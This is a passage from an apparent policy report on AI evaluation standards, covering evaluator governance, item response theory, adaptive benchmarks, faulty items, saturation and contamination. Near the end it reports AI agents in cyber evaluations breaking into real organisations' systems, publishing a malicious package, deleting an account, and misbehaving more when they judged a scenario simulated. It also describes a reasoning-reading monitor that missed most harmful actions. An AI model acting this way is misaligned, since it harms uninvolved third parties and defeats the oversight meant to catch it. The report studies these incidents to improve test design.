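The taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed for the EU would maintain evaluation standards under the bodies that the AI Act created. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would put a new federal body between developers and auditors. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo connected with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would divide the work according to the risk and the method. A fourth idea, which Hadfield and Clark set out in *Regulatory Markets*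 (2023), is for the government to license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

| Proposal | Who would steer | Who would pay | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU taskforce | Experts under EU bodies | Probably the EU budget | Too few experts who are free of ties to developers |
| Clearinghouse | A federal body | Developers that opt in | Developers that expect bad results stay out |
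| Sorting by risk and method | Government AI institutes | Governments, foundations and companies, depending on the evaluation | Officials weigh the criteria differently |
| Licensed private verifiers | The government sets goals, and verifiers choose the methods | The companies under review | Verifiers compete by being lenient |

The clearinghouse differs from a simple licensing scheme mainly in that it assigns verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose. Suppose there are 100 unsafe models to review. Four verifiers each approve 10 per cent of the unsafe models they see, and a fifth approves 50 per cent. If developers know these rates and can choose their verifier, they will all go to the fifth, which will approve 50 models. If a clearinghouse assigns the models evenly, the fifth sees only 20 and approves 10, while the other four approve 8 in total. The number of unsafe models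 approved falls from 50 to 18, even if the government never notices that one verifier is lax.

The clearinghouse would also accredit auditors against minimum standards and use the fees to support new auditors. But developers would pay the fees and submit to audits voluntarily, so a developer that disliked its last audit could leave and stop paying. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, which is one reason it wants private auditors to do the technical work. However, a government body would still oversee the auditors, and it could be subject to the same influence.

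Thurnherr and colleagues observe in their memo that no single kind of organisation is best at everything. Government institutes can be independent and can use classified data, but they are expensive to run. Third parties are flexible but harder to supervise. Companies have the expertise and the models, but also an obvious interest in a good result. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore ask first who is capable of developing an evaluation, and then who among them is suitable, judging by speed, independence and whether a public body could tell if the evaluation didn't work.

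Who should develop an evaluation can differ even within one field. Developing a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so the memo assigns it to government institutes. For a study of whether a model helps people with unclassified biological information, the memo recommends funding several third parties, and perhaps requiring companies to develop some evaluations that outsiders can verify.

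That last condition is the most useful part of the scheme because it allows that a company's own test can have value. The conflict of interest does less damage if a public body can run the test, inspect the items and find the flaws. Much of the evidence in METR's report on Anthropic would fail this condition, because nobody outside can inspect it. The memo also suggests that governments negotiate access to models on behalf of third parties, so that evaluators don't have to please developers to get it.

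The criteria have no weights, however, and Thurnherr and colleagues say their framework is not detailed enough to determine every decision. An official could give a cyber test to a company if speed matters most, or to a university if independence does.

Licensing, by contrast, could grow quickly, because the companies pay and the government has to supervise only the verifiers. But the payment is also a weakness, as it was for the credit rating agencies that gave high grades to risky mortgage securities before 2008 while the issuers paid their fees. A licence can make matters worse if it also protects the company that passes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

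All four leave the choice of an acceptable error rate to politics, but they can stop the company under test from also choosing the tester and owning the answers. Neutral assignment combined with a compulsory fee looks better able to prevent this than either proposal alone, though Congress would have to make it compulsory.

### Whether standards work

All these proposals assume that a good standard improves the systems it covers, but there is little direct evidence of this for AI. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), written under an agreement with NIST, finds that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how the development of standards affects innovation and trust. The main international committee on AI standards has had relatively few projects on measurement and none on monitoring how deployed systems affect society.

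Lane proposes that evaluators begin with a "theory of change", a written account of how a standard is supposed to lead to its goal. For a limit on false flags, it might run like this:

- Inputs: experts' time and a budget for test data.
- Activities: drafting, comment and trial runs.
- Outputs: a published standard.
- Outcomes: agencies test their screens and reject the bad ones.
- Goal: fewer honest claimants lose their benefits.

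An evaluator can then find out which step in the chain failed. If few agencies adopt the standard, the others may not have heard of it, or it may not suit their work. Better publicity would help only with the first problem.

The harder task is to work out what would have happened without the standard. If false flags fall by a third after an agency adopts the limit, the cause may be a better model that the vendor released that year. Lane recommends a comparison group and measurements from before the change. For instance, if 20 agencies adopt the limit in January and 20 similar ones adopt it a year later, an evaluator can compare the two groups during that year. If false flags fall by 30 per cent in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, the standard accounts for at most about 10 percentage points of the drop, provided that the groups were similar.

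Outside evaluation needn't cost much relative to the project being evaluated. Lane writes that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, but studies that use existing data can be quite cheap. One federal taskforce recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation of a national AI research resource. That is a little over 1 per cent of the resource's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

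The evaluator should also look for harm from the standards themselves. Governments can use technical standards to keep out foreign products, and a standard that only large companies can afford to meet may reduce competition without making anything safer.

Baseline measurements are the easiest part to lose, because nobody can collect them after the change. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, so its regulators have until then to record how often those systems make mistakes.

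## Choosing test data that are informative

A regulator that wants to measure how often a fraud screen makes mistakes has to choose which claims to test it on. Ten thousand simple claims, from people with one job and one bank account, would be easy to collect, but the regulator would learn little from them if nearly every screen on the market handles them perfectly.

Test data are informative if some possible result would change what someone does. In a hypothetical example, an agency thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its new screen is good enough, but it won't switch it on until it is at least 85 per cent sure. It can run only one of two tests.

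| | Test on easy claims | Test on difficult claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a good screen passes | 99% | 90% |
| Chance that a bad screen passes | 95% | 20% |
| Agency's confidence after a pass | 71% | 91% |
| Agency's confidence after a fail | 32% | 23% |

The agency would leave the screen off whatever the result of a test on the easy claims, so it might as well save the money. A test on the difficult claims is more useful because a pass would persuade the agency to turn the screen on, even though a good screen fails that test one time in ten.

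INESIA's advice to start from the decision applies to choosing test data too. According to UK AISI, the French institute also wants evaluators to know who will use the result, begin with light tests that show whether there is anything worth pursuing, and state the limitations in their reports. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* describes practitioners who already work roughly like this, looking for enough clarity, at the right time, to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause.

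The rule is harder to apply to a baseline because nobody knows yet which decisions the baseline will inform. The regulator can at least keep the result for each claim as well as the average, so that someone with a narrower question in 2029 can use only the results for the relevant claims.

### When a cheap test is enough

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, ask how much testing the EU may lawfully demand from the developer of a powerful model. EU law requires such demands to be proportionate, so a regulator has to weigh what an evaluation reveals about a risk against its cost and its intrusion into the developer's business. They suggest four criteria for the first half of that comparison:

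- **Realistic.** The test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and messy inputs.
- **Sensitive.** The test can detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes can't do this, and neither can one that every model fails.
- **Specific.** The test measures something that matters to the risk in question.
- **Rigorous.** The test is valid and reliable.

The case study is about a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest of three available evaluations, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the segments of code that contain planted flaws. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw when shown the code containing it is unlikely to succeed without that help. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and,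 only if the result is worrying, ask for BountyBench, which is closer to the way security experts work, or CyberGym, which is more expensive still.

If the cheap test costs €2,000 and the full one €50,000, testing 20 models in full costs €1 million. If all 20 take the cheap test first and the 15 that fail skip the full one, the total falls to €290,000. The savings shrink as models improve and more of them pass the cheap test. This approach also depends on each failure being genuine, and a harness that can't parse a model's answers will give a capable model a score of zero.

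Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a settled way to compare how informative two whole evaluations are, but researchers in educational testing settled on a way to compare single test items decades ago.

### Item response theory

Item response theory relates a test-taker's ability to its chance of answering each item correctly. A common version, the two-parameter logistic model, gives this chance as

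P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where

- P is the probability that the system answers the item correctly;
- exp is the exponential function;
- θ (theta) is the system's ability;
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, so a system with θ = b has a 50 per cent chance;
- a is the item's discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance rises as ability increases.

The information that one answer provides about the system's ability is

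I = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5 and approaches zero as the answer becomes predictable. The table shows the information from items of different difficulty for a system with an ability of 2. All the items have a = 1.5.

| Item difficulty (b) | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed to equal one item of difficulty 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 98.9% | 0.024 | 23 |
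| 0 | 95.3% | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.024 | 23 |

An item that is far too hard is as uninformative as one that is far too easy. Information adds across separate items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items of difficulty −1 give a standard error of about 0.64, while a hundred of difficulty 2 give 0.13.

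The difference also appears in ordinary scores. If a second system has an ability of 2.5, the two systems should score 98.9 and 99.5 per cent on the easy items, a gap that a few lucky answers could produce. On the items of difficulty 2, they should score 50 and 68 per cent.

Discrimination strongly affects how informative an item is, because the formula squares it. The maximum information from an item with a = 0.5 is a ninth of the maximum from one with a = 1.5. Low discrimination is often a sign of a bad item. For example, if the answer key is wrong, strong systems lose the mark for giving the right answer, so scores on the item have little to do with ability.

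The model assumes that a very weak system has almost no chance of a correct answer, although random guessing is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options. It also summarises ability in one number, which would hide a fraud screen's weakness on one group of claimants.

### Shorter tests and adaptive tests

The first reduced benchmarks tested every model on the same short list of items. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 items, from 100 carefully chosen items. But a fixed list can't suit every model, since an item of the right difficulty for a weak model may be trivial for a strong one.

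Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead choose the items for each model during the test, as some computerised exams do for students:

1. They estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item from the past results of 102 language models.
2. They give the new model a first item, which is the same for every model.
3. They estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
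4. They give it whichever unused item provides the most information at that ability.
5. They repeat the last two steps until they reach a set number of items, or until the estimate is precise enough.

They tested this on six models, using 61 to 94 saved versions from each model's training. The table compares three ways of choosing 100 items per benchmark, with results averaged over six benchmarks. Rank error is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. Instability is how much the score fluctuated between successive versions, relative to the overall change. Lower is better for both.

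| Method | Rank error | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random items, ordinary accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Adaptive items | 8.7 | 6.1 |

The fixed list predicted ranks much better than random items, but it was less stable. Adaptive testing did better on both measures. On MMLU it beat random selection with one-fiftieth as many items. It also nearly eliminated items with known answer-key errors, which appeared about once in 100 adaptive tests of 100 items, compared with 75 times in 100 random ones.

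The method is unreliable at the top of the scale. If none of the 102 models answered an item correctly, the data can't show whether it is slightly or much harder than the others, so all such items get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the old ones quickly reaches these items, and the test can no longer measure how good it is. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item estimates regularly. Their own test models had at most 65 billion parameters and were still in training, so they were very different from a finished agent that works for hours on one task.

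A standard with a pass mark also poses a practical difficulty, because two vendors would answer different questions and the one that failed would want to know why its questions were harder. Exam boards answer that the ability estimate already accounts for difficulty, but the regulator would have to defend the statistical model as well as the questions. NAAIMES still lists as an open question whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice.

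Adaptive tests measure one model's ability precisely, but developers often need to make comparisons, such as which of two datasets would train a better large model. A developer can train a small model on each dataset and pick the one that produces the better model, but this works only if the datasets rank the same way at the larger size. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for benchmarks on which the ranking stays the same.

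Signal here means the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints, also divided by the average. For example, if models range from 30 to 50 per cent on one benchmark and the standard deviation is 2 points, the ratio of signal to noise is 10. If they range from 38 to 42 per cent on a second benchmark and the standard deviation is 1 point, the ratio is 4, even though the second benchmark is less noisy.

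Across models trained on 25 different datasets, neither signal nor noise alone was a good guide to whether small-model rankings would hold. The ratio of signal to noise was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.79. Some subsets with fewer than half of a benchmark's items had a better ratio than the full benchmark and led to better decisions. So adding items can make a benchmark worse if they mostly add noise.

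### Why item-level results matter

All of this requires item-level results. To estimate an item's difficulty, a researcher needs to know which models got it right, and a leaderboard average of 87 per cent doesn't show this. Developers and benchmark operators usually have these results but often publish only the total.

The other obstacle, described in OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation*, is that published results sit in many repositories in incompatible formats, so combining them requires custom code for each. OpenEval is an open repository that puts items, answers and scores into one format. It contains more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, an average of about 67 per item.

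Publishing test items lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. But fitting the statistical model requires only a table of ones and zeros, with a code number for each item. An organization that keeps its questions private could publish that table, and outsiders could check whether some items fail to separate strong systems from weak ones, though they would need the text of the items to find out why.

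### Humanity's First Exam

A test item can be very informative about which system is better even if it is nothing like the system's normal work. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) provides a clear example. Its 544 prompts are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The researchers started with failures that people had shared on social media, worked out which skills were involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They asked each of five models every candidate question four times, and kept a question only if any model made a mistake on it. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that ordinary people could relate to it and that a failure would be shocking. The final benchmark groups the prompts into families of four close variants.

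The best five of 18 models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of being right on each try, independent of the others, it will get four answers in a row right 89 per cent of the time and 16 in a row 61 per cent of the time. The consistency score is still useful to a user who needs 16 correct answers, but it isn't evidence of a separate defect that the single-try score missed. To find one, an evaluator would have to check whether the mistakes are concentrated on a few prompts or spread across many.

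How the questions were chosen also limits what anyone can conclude from either score. Suppose that only 300 of 10,000 simple questions ever cause a model to make an error, and a test uses only those 300. A model that gets 3 per cent of them wrong, and none of the other 9,700, has an error rate of 3 per cent on the test but 0.09 per cent on the whole pool. A company that expected its customers to see errors 3 per cent of the time would overestimate the rate by a factor of more than 30.

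Chance also affects which questions are selected. With five models and four tries each, each question is tried 20 times. If each try has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong, the question has about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one mistake and being selected. Some of the selected questions will therefore cause fewer mistakes when the same models try them again. Models that share the weaknesses of the original five may also look worse on these questions than models with different weaknesses.

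The benchmark supports the claim that leading models still make mistakes on tasks that most people find easy, and a comparison within it can show where progress is slow. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and that letting models reason for longer helped far less on visual tasks than on text. The 73 per cent figure depends on how many visual prompts the benchmark contains. The finding about reasoning is more reliable because it compares the same models on the same prompts.

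### Representative data for whole systems

A buyer usually wants to know how a product will perform on the buyer's own cases. The test data should therefore resemble those cases, even if many are too easy to separate one product from another.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives three criteria for informative test data. First, the items should match the system's purpose. For a system that writes medical notes, for instance, an evaluator should use summaries of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions. Second, the data should cover the relevant topics, kinds of failure, and levels of difficulty. The evaluator lists these categories beforehand and picks a suitable number of cases from each. Third, the interactions should be realistic, with vague requests, different kinds of users, and some people who mean harm.

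The rest of the test has to be realistic too. A customer-service chatbot may have filters, a memory of earlier conversations and a tool that issues refunds, and a test that bypasses these does not evaluate the system customers use. NAAIMES also warns that automatic scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a fraud screen's yes-or-no decision is easy to score, but the letter it sends to a claimant is not, and the letter may be what causes the distress.

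Real cases are often scarce or confidential, so evaluators may have to generate artificial ones. Singapore AISI recommends starting from a small set of good examples, varying them, and checking the results with experts and against real user logs. Without that check, test cases written by a language model may be unrealistically tidy, with claimants who all spell correctly and answer every question on the form.

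An evaluator can include extra difficult cases and still estimate the overall error rate if it knows how common those cases are. Suppose 5 per cent of honest claimants are self-employed. A random sample of 1,000 honest claimants would contain only about 50 self-employed people, too few to measure their error rate well. The agency could instead test 500 self-employed and 500 other honest claimants. If the screen wrongly flags 6 per cent of the first group and 0.4 per cent of the second, the plain average is 3.2 per cent, but weighting each group by its share of honest claimants gives an overall rate of (0.05 × 6) + (0.95 × 0.4), or about 0.7 per cent.

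The agency can make this correction because it chose the proportions and knows the true ones. Doing the same for Humanity's First Exam would require knowing how often users ask each kind of question, including the kinds that the filter removed.

### Faulty items

Even well-chosen items are no help if they are faulty, and faulty items matter more as systems improve. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, including 20 on which all correct answers are marked wrong. Those 20 account for 20 of the best system's 400 failures when it scores 60 per cent, but 20 of its 30 failures when it scores 97 per cent. A "hard" version built from those 30 items would be mostly faulty.

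SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The system has to change the code to fix each problem, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI paid software engineers to screen the tasks in 2024, and developers then used the benchmark widely in their announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or task descriptions for at least 59.4 per cent of them.

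The most common fault, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was an overly narrow test that rejected working code, for example by requiring a particular function name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, and the audit gives no rate for the other 362. But 82 flawed tasks are enough to make comparisons between the highest-scoring systems unreliable. A system that solved every sound task but could not guess the hidden requirements of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. A system that scored higher could be good at guessing, or could have been trained on the original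 solutions.

Faults can also raise scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which mainly covers whether a system can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and whether the scoring correctly detects success. The paper reports that an agent that did nothing would pass 38 per cent of the time on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In some of these tasks the customer asks for something against the rules, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged.

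Zhu and colleagues estimate that such problems can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100 per cent in relative terms. When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 per cent.

A standard could require every benchmark report to include the score of an agent that does nothing, which takes a few minutes to obtain. Item response theory can help find the other sort of fault, since an item that strong systems fail as often as weak ones is suspicious. It can't help with an item that every system fails, because a broken item and a very hard one would both have only zeros. Someone has to read those items, as OpenAI's engineers did.

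### Data from systems in use

Even a careful test set is small and contains only the cases its writers thought of. If a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 conversations, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A product that handles a million conversations a day makes the mistake about ten times daily, but someone still has to notice it.

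NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, from March 2026, sorts this kind of evidence into six categories. The examples are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example for a fraud screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | False flags rise after a change in benefit rules |
| Operations | Whether the service runs reliably | Claims wait for hours because a server is overloaded |
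| Human factors | How people understand and use the system | Caseworkers approve every flag without reading the file |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Fraudsters learn which phrases avoid a flag |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | The agency keeps claimants' data for too long |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects on society | Eligible people stop applying |

Pre-release tests can cover much of the first category and some of the security problems. They are a poor way to learn about the last category, since people who stop applying never appear in a test set. But nobody should wait for deployment data to find out whether a model can help make a weapon.

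Data from a system's use are also less complete than their volume suggests. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that deploying a system can change whose outcomes are available for later evaluation. A fraud screen has this effect because investigators normally look only at the claims it flags.

Suppose the screen handles 100,000 claims and flags 2,000, of which 900 turn out to be fraudulent. The agency knows that 1,100 flags were wrong, but it doesn't know how many of the 98,000 unchecked claims are fraudulent. If 0.1 per cent are, the screen catches about 90 per cent of all fraud. If 1 per cent are, it catches less than half. The agency's records look the same in both cases, and another year of them won't show which is true. If the vendor retrains the screen on these records, the new version will have no information about the kinds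 of fraud that the old one missed.

The agency can fill the gap by checking some unflagged claims at random. In a sample of 1,000, it would expect to find about one fraudulent claim if the screen catches 90 per cent of fraud, and about ten if it catches less than half. It can also add the cases it finds to the test set for the next version. Singapore AISI also recommends using the tests before release to supply a set of cases to rerun regularly and to help decide which results should trigger a fresh assessment.

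Random checks place a burden on people that ordinary test data don't. At least 990 of those 1,000 people will probably be honest, and the agency will investigate them only to find out how well its software works. The agency can reduce the burden by checking records it already holds before it contacts anyone.

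## Keeping a standard current as AI systems change

An agency that adds newly discovered kinds of fraud to its test set every year gets a better test, but it can no longer compare this year's result directly with last year's. If it keeps the test unchanged, the results stay comparable, but the test slowly stops being useful.

A test can stop being useful in four main ways. Leading systems may all score near the maximum (saturation). Test items may get into the training data (contamination). The system being tested may change in kind, as when a chatbot that answered questions becomes an agent that takes actions. Or the system may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

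### Saturation

METR, the non-profit evaluator that now has a team inside Anthropic, ran into saturation with its best-known measurement, the time horizon. METR gives AI agents a set of software tasks and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve relating the human time for a task to the agent's chance of success. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

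On 29 January 2026 METR published a larger set of tasks. Five weeks later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the benchmark as nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, compared with about four times for GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about three and a half hours. METR had too few long tasks to show where the newer model began to fail.

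The estimates also became more sensitive to statistical choices. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those for older models changed less (METR, 2026). In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A rule triggered by a 24-hour horizon would have been almost impossible to apply until November, when METR published results from harder tasks.

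Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, think saturation now takes only months. They recommend making new benchmarks hard enough that leading models score only 0.1 to 10 per cent, which leaves room for improvement. That is sensible for tracking progress, but a buyer's test still has to include the easy cases the product will handle in use.

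### Contamination

Suppose a system would normally get 60 per cent of a benchmark's items right, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of all the items. It scores 20 + (0.8 × 60), or 68 per cent. If the pass mark is 65 per cent, it passes without being any better at the task.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam looked for this kind of memory in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave models the description of a software bug from SWE-bench Verified, with no access to the code, and asked which file contained the bug. Models named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time, but at most 53 per cent of the time on bugs from software projects outside the benchmark. The gap suggests that the models had seen some of this material before, but it doesn't measure contamination alone, because some projects have file names that are easier to guess. It also doesn't show how many points contamination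 added to any model's benchmark score.

### From answering to acting

A chatbot test mostly has to fix the questions and the scoring. El Filali and Bedar argue that an agent's input also includes the tools and the starting state of the environment, including which files are on the disk. An agent can also do damage during the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. In each test, the model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake.

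In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used a password that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but another configuration error prevented it. It tried seven more times to give up and eventually broke into a stranger's machine.

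Each of these faults suggests something for a standard to specify.

| What went wrong in the test | What a standard could require |
| --- | --- |
| The prompt said there was no internet, but there was | The tester tries to reach the internet from inside the environment before each run, and the run stops if anything gets out |
| No prompt listed the systems that were in scope | A written list of permitted targets, and a check that no fictional name belongs to a real organisation |
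| The command for giving up didn't work | A tested way to stop, which the scoring treats as an acceptable result |
| Runs continued for 10 to 34 hours of active work | Live monitoring by someone, or some software, with the power to halt the run |
| Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident | A complete record of every run and of its network access |

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation would not be enough for every test. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 also led to unauthorised actions, and there the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A standard therefore has to record whether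 the network is open and what happens if the agent gets past a boundary.

The scope statement affects the results as well as the safety of the test. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with small changes. In the original version, the model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays. The rate fell to about 23 per cent when a banner on the company's system prohibited access, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. It fell to zero with an explicit note from the operator. Two laboratories that word the scope differently could report very different rates of misconduct for the same model.

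But if every test prompt includes a firm prohibition, nobody learns what the model does when a careless customer leaves it out. It seems better to run two tests. A test of hacking skill can state the boundaries as clearly as possible, while a test of judgement can leave them vague inside a simulation with no connection to outside systems.

### Models that recognise a test

Building such a simulation is difficult because the model may notice that it is one. The usual worry is that the model will then behave better than it would in real use, but in Anthropic's experiments after the incidents the problem was that models behaved worse. Anthropic ran its models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting a malicious package. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude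 Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had stated that the situation was in some way fake.

A rate like this combines how often the model decides that the test environment is fake with how often it then misbehaves. Suppose one model decides this in 90 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 90 per cent of those, for a rate of 81 per cent. Another decides this in 40 per cent of runs and misbehaves in 80 per cent of those, for a rate of 32 per cent. Most of the difference comes from how often each model decided the environment was fake, and a more convincing simulation could lower both rates without any change in the models. A standard could at least require testers to report the two numbers separately.

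Evaluators should still give the harmful runs some weight. In the real incident, Mythos 5 also repeatedly and wrongly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the incident was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its July conclusion that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue.

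The same reasoning can mislead an automated grader. A monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning flagged only about 1 per cent of its actions in the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the prompts, actions and results, it flagged about half. For another model, the monitor flagged fewer actions without the reasoning, because it had relied on passages in which the model admitted the harm. A standard for testing agents should therefore specify what the grader sees, and perhaps require grading both with and without the reasoning.

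Much of this comes from Anthropic's examination of its own models, though it has also engaged METR to investigate the incidents independently.

### Review cycles

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 100-fold in two years (24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100). The table shows the same calculation for some actual review periods.

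| Period | Where it applies | Growth in task length if the trend held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | Updated reports on a company's most capable models, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 3-fold |
| 2 years | Review of the code itself | 100-fold |
| 3 years | Review of an ISO technical specification | 1,000-fold |
| 5 years | Review of a full ISO standard | 100,000-fold |

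These are the longest normal gaps, and a committee can start a review earlier. But in a review it only decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the document. If an ISO committee waits five years and then takes three to write a revision, users work with the old text for eight years.

The bottom row is not a forecast. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours in November, so a 100,000-fold increase would mean tasks that take a person more than a thousand years. Even the two-year figure applies only to METR's tasks, most of which have answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's reports of AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

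Standards committees would fall behind even if the trend were much slower. If task length doubled only once a year, it would grow 32-fold in the five years between reviews of an ISO standard. The EU's code partly avoids this problem by having companies update their reports every six months while its own text stays unchanged for two years. This works for a document that mostly specifies process, but one that contains test items and pass marks needs a way to revise them.

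### Ways to revise a standard

The simplest way to keep a standard current is to publish numbered versions. This takes little effort. METR, for example, still shows results from both of its earlier task sets, clearly labelled. But a vendor whose system scored better on version 1 can keep quoting that result, which is why MLCommons declares results from retired versions of AILuminate obsolete.

A standards body can also let events trigger a review. For example, it might commit to reviewing a standard within 60 days if three developers' systems score above 95 per cent, or if an accident occurs during a test. This suits a field that moves unevenly. However, someone has to watch for the trigger, and a developer that likes the current test can delay publishing a score that would trigger a review. Some triggers also come too late. Anthropic added an impossible hacking task to its pre-release tests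 only after its models had attacked real companies. The FDA's change control plans work similarly for products, with conditions agreed in advance.

A sunset clause makes the standard lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Gasser and colleagues want an expiry date in every major evaluation framework, and it would force a decision that a busy committee might otherwise put off. But if the replacement is late, no standard applies, and the European standards bodies missed their deadline for the AI Act by more than a year. A company that disliked the standard could escape it by delaying the replacement. One way to reduce this risk is to let old test results expire while the requirement stays in force, so that the developer has to retest.

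Maintainers can deal with contamination more directly by replacing some or all of the items in each round, because newly written items can't have been in the training data of a model that already exists. New items cost more as the tasks get longer. If three people each attempt a 16-hour task to establish how long it takes, that one item uses 48 hours of skilled labour. By January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

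### NIST's sequestered tests

Keeping the items secret makes them last longer. In a sequestered test, the body that holds the data runs the test itself, and developers never see the items. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). From the road map by NIST (2026) and the details in NIST's *AITE Overview*, it works roughly as follows:

1. A data provider, such as a laboratory, submits an original dataset that nobody else can get, together with a meaningful task. In the early phases NIST selects datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects.
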